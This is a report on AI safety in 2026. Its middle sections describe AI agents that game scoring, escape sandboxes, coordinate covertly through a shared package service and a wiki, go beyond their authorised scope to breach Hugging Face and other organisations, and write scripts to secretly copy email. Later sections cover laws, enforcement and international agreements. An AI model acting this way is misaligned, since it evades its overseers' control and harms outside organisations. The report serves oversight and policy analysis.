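The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could learn from their scores and try again, while the researchers could not revise an idea after submitting it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably improved it. Still, the agents were much cheaper, using about $4 of AI time per hour, while the researchers earned $150.

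Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet had been trying to raise Opus's score on that same audit, so the result is weak evidence about failures the audit did not cover.

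A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. The model that confirmed these cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could manipulate the tests.

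The study measures a research method that needs a good test for each failure, and much alignment research has no such test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard for people to check. AI agents could then produce persuasive research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer would wrongly believe that its next model was safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of this danger. Automation may therefore help most with the problems that researchers understand best.

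### How much effort goes into safety research

Public funding for this work is small compared with the cost of developing one leading AI system. AISI reported that the Alignment Project, a research fund it supports with partners, had £27 million in February 2026 and 60 projects in its first group. That averages at most £450,000 per project.

The fund's budget can't show what share of AI spending goes to safety, because it leaves out what developers and universities spend themselves. Any estimate also depends heavily on what one counts. Counting published papers misses research that companies keep private, and counting staff by job title misses engineers who build filters as part of ordinary product work. When counting spending, it is unclear whether teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safety expense or part of making a product that customers will accept. If agents can do more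 of the research at $4 an hour, staff numbers and budgets will also become less accurate measures of how much work gets done.

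## What the AI incidents of 2026 revealed

Several times in 2026, AI agents escaped their testing or training environments and interfered with outside organisations' systems. Each incident offers evidence of how a developer manages risk in practice, including what precautions it had taken, what its staff noticed and whom they told. In the best-documented incident, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, in July.

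### How OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left out many of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It also did not run the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Containment therefore depended heavily on the sandboxes.

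The sandboxes had already failed in earlier training runs. In May, agents began using the package service as a message board to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI observed both at about that time. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board but advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the package service, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

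The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and built a new message board that day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

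The agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the required answers but expected the scoring program to check their method, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about that program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this behaviour. The company had trained the unreleased research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. Some agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and declined to take part, while others recognised this but carried on.

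Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

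OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July because the agents had also broken into its systems. They had gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compared their evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI made its role public the next day. The company might have taken much longer to discover the attack on Hugging Face if the agents had not also broken into its network.

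OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from this incident. Even so, it suggests that a large part of the failure was that OpenAI did not monitor these tests of hacking ability, where it had deliberately removed other safeguards. It was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents.

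The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could check only part of OpenAI's account. They spent six days at the company and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. The company's own investigation was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the main source on how its staff handled the warnings.

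### Other incidents, and how long the news took

Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has also acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Even government testers have struggled to contain agents. In an AISI exercise, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

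OpenAI has found many more incidents involving its own agents since July. It is searching about 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity, and the Hugging Face breach is still the most severe case it has identified, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, including four Australian government bodies. In one incident, which was not a break-in, agents went beyond their instructions by taking freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere online.

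A dash in the table marks a missing or unclear date.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer noticed | Those affected told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents, German wiki | By June | – | – | By 7 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – |
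| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents, US government websites | Summer | – | By 26 September | 25 September |
| OpenAI's agent, escape during training | 20 September | Within minutes (alleged) | – | About 25 September |
| Independent researcher's agent, WorkOS | 25–30 October | – | By 6 November | 2 November by WorkOS |
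| OpenAI's agent, email scripts never run | Autumn | – | – | 18 November |

The Australian case had one of the longest known delays. An agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the agents first broke in.

A deadline for notifying victims, counted from discovery, would have shortened the delay if OpenAI knew about the access in June and kept quiet. It would have changed nothing if OpenAI found the access only in September, while searching old records, because the failure was then in detection rather than reporting. In the Hugging Face case, detection took eight of the nine days. Whenever OpenAI found the access, the Australian government went twelve weeks without a warning that it should check its own records.

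The German wiki is stronger evidence of a reporting failure. OpenAI's agents had used the site to get round their restrictions, and when its moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down, but the timing of the visits is circumstantial evidence and does not show how much anyone at OpenAI understood. OpenAI later confirmed the activity (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*), but apparently had not planned to disclose it.

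An incident like this doesn't require a frontier developer. In October an agent took customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that makes software for developers. WorkOS noticed on 30 October but learned the likely cause only when a security researcher came forward. The researcher had been running tests with an AI hacking framework and said the agent had escaped its sandbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). If the researcher had stayed silent, WorkOS might still think a criminal had taken the records.

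### Pauses, halted tests and a shelved release

After the July alert, OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind the breach. Four days later it shut down another version it had missed from the same model family. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that its largest planned training runs were still on hold.

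OpenAI then tightened its rules. Monitors must now cover all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Those changes were tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape but was still slow to stop one. The two-hour delay would also exceed the 30-minute limit, if the alert was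 severe enough for that limit to apply.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on US government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by OpenAI's count. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

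During the overhaul, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. Some found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access from its training environment. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may exist.

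Outsiders have also confirmed less about the repairs than about the problems. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

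In September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that a developer will give up a launch because of how a model behaves, before it harms anyone. The decision did not stop development for long, since by December AISI was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

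OpenAI has acknowledged that its pauses were costly and delayed its research. But the company decided when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to start again.

### How well the companies managed the incidents

The record can be read as repeated failure. OpenAI had reasons to intervene in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and it restarted its tests without understanding what had gone wrong. An agent escaped again in September, after weeks of extra security work. Outsiders noticed the trouble at Hugging Face and on the German wiki before OpenAI acknowledged any part in it. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by November, although it had told investigators of more than 80, not all of which were successful attacks.

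OpenAI's defenders can point out that the known harm was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to the hacking tests, and its chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. The Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the same day it connected them to the attack, and told the public the next day.

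OpenAI has also disclosed at least one near miss. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company reported on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. A company that wanted to reveal as little as possible could easily have withheld this.

Even the state suing OpenAI accepts that the company noticed the September escape quickly, which is fairly strong evidence that detection has improved. The evidence of good containment is much weaker. In July the agents held administrator access in parts of two companies' systems. OpenAI did not know they were there, so it did nothing to limit what they took from Hugging Face. The attack faded partly because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Harm probably stayed limited largely because the agents were looking for help with a test.

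In autumn 2026, an attacker used an AI agent against Perplexity, an AI company, which blocked every attempt. The same operation took control of a customer's account at a second company and collected stored passwords at a third, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026). The attack suggests that small losses in accidental cases are a poor guide to what capable agents could do. It is not evidence of how well developers contain their own agents, because the misuse was deliberate.

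People also disagree about whether the July breach was a loss of control. Stuart Russell, one of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, considers it a significant one. It meets the broad definition because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for eleven days, and the company could not stop them because it had not noticed. Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition excludes it, since OpenAI was able to stop the tests soon after the alert.

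The incidents are stronger evidence about internal testing than about AI products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software setup of its public products. This is reassuring for customers, but the most capable models spend months inside a company before release, often with incomplete safety training, and they can harm people outside the company during that time.

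A few self-reported cases cannot show how often agents escape, because companies rarely publish the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI did measure a rate, 10 in 122, but it comes from one exercise and may not apply to other models or tasks. The cases also cannot show which developer is safest. OpenAI has reported far more incidents than Anthropic, but it has also been searching an enormous archive for them, and a company that doesn't look for incidents will have none to report. No Chinese developer appears in the table, which could reflect better containment, less testing of this kind or less disclosure. It is also unclear whether escapes became more common during 2026 or companies became better at finding them.

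Companies currently have considerable freedom to decide which incidents to disclose. OpenAI plans a disclosure framework. METR wants every company to log incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Such logs would make the cases easier to compare. To calculate how often agents escape, outsiders would also need to know how many ran without incident.

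## What national laws require and whether they are enforced

Laws can limit companies' freedom to decide how they test their models and which incidents they disclose. Most frontier AI laws require developers to describe their precautions and report what goes wrong, but few let an official stop a release. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no fine or order against a frontier developer under the European or American frontier AI laws.

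The table compares the main rules with a voluntary American accord.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies offering such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Requests for information |
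| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | The state's emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No reported penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Main duties January 2027 | Too early |
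| China, generative AI rules | Services open to the public in mainland China | Register algorithms, assess security, control content | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | August 2023 | Regulators have taken unregistered services offline |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | None specific to frontier AI | AISI, with developers' consent | None | – | – |
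| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | The companies and their auditors | None | September 2026 | Not legally enforceable |

### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company behind such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies must also have outside experts test very capable models.

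In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment and medical devices until December 2027 or August 2028. The Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can set vague thresholds and still fully obey the law. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 were mostly vague.

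California's SB 53 could have been stricter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 then lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Bills that New York and Illinois were considering in 2025 would have required yearly outside audits (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

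China's rules apply to services the public can use and exempt research and development that stays inside a company. They mainly govern content, and as the Future of Life Institute noted, none explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. Britain has one of the most capable testing bodies in the world, but no statute requires developers to let it test their models.

The penalties differ enormously. The EU could fine a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. (The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.) California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Bad publicity would probably deter such a company more than California's fine.

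### How the EU can restrict a model

The European Commission gained its power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It has four main tools:

1. *Request for information.* The AI Office asks a company for documents or answers. A false or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.
2. *Evaluation.* If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
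3. *Market restriction.* The Commission can tell the company to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict access to the model in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it.
4. *Fine.* The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

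The Commission doesn't have to use every tool before it imposes a fine. The market restriction matters most for safety because it can stop people from using a dangerous model. It works much better on hosted models than on open-weight ones.

So far the Commission appears to have used only the first tool. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, and that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The companies replied, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had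 happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed.

Some news outlets called this an investigation in October. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, telling ECO and other Portuguese newspapers that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible.

She also said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. This was partly, she said, because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That seriously limits any reporting law, because a developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed.

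It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some lawyers think it covers only models that are already on the market, and the agents escaped during internal testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. According to the official, this had happened with Hugging Face. A company could contest this interpretation in court, particularly since an unreleased research model carried out most of that attack. If the Commission lost, its powers would begin only at release, and the known escapes from testing happened before then.

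### California's law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it did not cover the breach, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is partly because the statute counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, said that settling for SB 53 was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

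California then turned to much older kinds of law, which apply to any business. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, and misled people about how strictly it controlled the tests. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

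OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted letters. No court has ruled on these claims.

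The lawsuit supports part of Lind's argument that existing laws can deal with AI. If Bonta wins, a court could impose stricter rules on OpenAI's testing than SB 53 does. But he sued four months after the breach, a judgment could take years, and it would bind only OpenAI.

### The federal inquiry and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. The main federal action against developers is an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Walker (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas (legal demands for documents) in October.

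Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives. It has previously acted against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data, so it has some precedent for treating carelessness as an offence. Consumer law applies less clearly to an attack on another company's servers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

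The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further than the FTC can, at least on paper. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. SB 53 does not require an outside auditor, so a company that honoured the accord might do more than California law requires. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that dropped its auditor would face only embarrassment, not the lawsuit it could face for breaking SB 53.

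### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the states have written most of the American rules. Opponents have repeatedly tried to override them. Congress came close to imposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

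In July 2026, about three months before it sent its subpoenas, the FTC also voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. States may therefore weaken their laws under pressure even if the federal government has no legal power to overrule them.

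The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The version that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

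The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The concern about small businesses applies less to frontier rules than to AI rules in general, because small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations.

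Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep their powers over matters such as fraud and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objects to a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

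The midterm elections of November 2026 weakened the campaign against state laws. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

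A new federal law is still far from certain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which would require at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. There is some support in both parties, and more than two dozen House members, including Republicans, have joined a new caucus on AI safety. States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that resembles SB 53.

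### What a law does not prove about safety

A statute, like a company's pledge, is evidence only that a duty exists. A developer could have published the framework that SB 53 requires, followed it fully and still lost control of its agents in July. The laws in California, the EU and China deal more with what companies release than with internal testing, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped.

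The lack of fines does not prove that the laws have failed, either. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and a careful investigation takes longer than that. Some companies may also have improved their practices to avoid a penalty, which enforcement records would not show. Comparing the number of incidents before and after a law took effect would provide better evidence, but nobody has reliable counts.

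### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Legislators disagree about how much evidence of harm they need before they regulate. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers argued in 2024 that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. A law based on a wrong guess about the risk could impose costs for years and miss the real danger.

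Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that would have let researchers learn from it. A long run of safe operation can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. Industries also have an interest in asking for more proof, as tobacco companies did for decades. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen researchers they are answering had ties to AI businesses that the seventeen's article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read that article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

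Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what a company may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation governs how the company does it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They think ignorance about AI risks is a reason to pass process rules soon, because these rules produce the evidence needed to decide on substantive ones.

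The two sides are closer than they sound. Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 article, was also a lead writer of the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. That report counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. It favours transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. The main remaining dispute is whether a government should be able to restrict a model before it has harmed anyone, which EU law allows and California law does not.

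The events of 2026 partly support each side. A good deal of evidence came out without any disclosure law, but it came out late and in pieces. The evidence-first side can point out that legislators who acted early focused on the wrong risks, because those who wrote SB 53 did not anticipate a harmful escape that injured nobody.

Even some ambitious proposals had the same gap. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed that, before releasing each frontier system, developers write a structured argument that it was safe. They would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened the argument, and a government agency could make them fix the cause. This reporting requirement would cover many near misses that SB 53 does not. But the proposal covered only systems that were already public, so it would not have applied to an unreleased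 research model like the one behind most of the July attack.

LawAI, a legal research institute, has suggested ways for governments to act early without committing to the wrong rules. One is to build expertise, information channels and legal powers now, and decide later how to use them. After the summer's incidents, LawAI's head of US policy called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

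LawAI also suggests passing a law that takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In one example, officials would first have to find that an automated tool could identify which models the law covers, with an error rate of at most 1% and at a cost of no more than $10,000 per model. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait in exchange for their opponents accepting the rules in advance. LawAI acknowledges that an administration opposed to regulation could put off the finding for years.

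## What governments have agreed internationally

National laws do little about an AI system that a foreign company trains abroad. Governments have therefore also tried to manage AI risks together, through summits, new UN bodies and, since September 2026, an official dialogue between the United States and China. None of these efforts yet requires either country to restrain its developers or gives outsiders a way to check what those developers do.

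### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Representatives of 29 governments attended, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Summit*. The United States and China signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories promised to cooperate but accepted no limits on what their developers could build. The summit's most useful product has probably been the International AI Safety Report.

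The main result of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks. Two years later, Mistral and Z.ai had still not kept that promise.

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

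India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, but it was voluntary and very general.

As the summits' names changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", their agenda broadened. This is understandable, since a country without a frontier developer may care more about access to AI than about how developers elsewhere test their models. But the broader agenda left less time for severe risks, and the later declarations were no more demanding than Bletchley's.

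### The institutes' network and the UN bodies

In November 2024, AI security institutes from several countries formed a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare their test methods and run joint tests of models, which helps show whether a result in one country would hold in another. The United States is a member, but China is not. The members cannot make a developer cooperate.

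In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise AI research each year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, with its first session scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The two bodies give every country a voice, including those with no AI developers of their own, but neither covers military AI or has the power to inspect companies or impose rules. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

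The UN Security Council can impose obligations on states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so the council cannot bind either country against that country's will. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the council's members about AI on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### The US-China incident channel

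If an AI agent escaped from an American company's tests and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt warning from the United States would make that less likely. In May 2026, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggested a "no-blame" hotline for such cases, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

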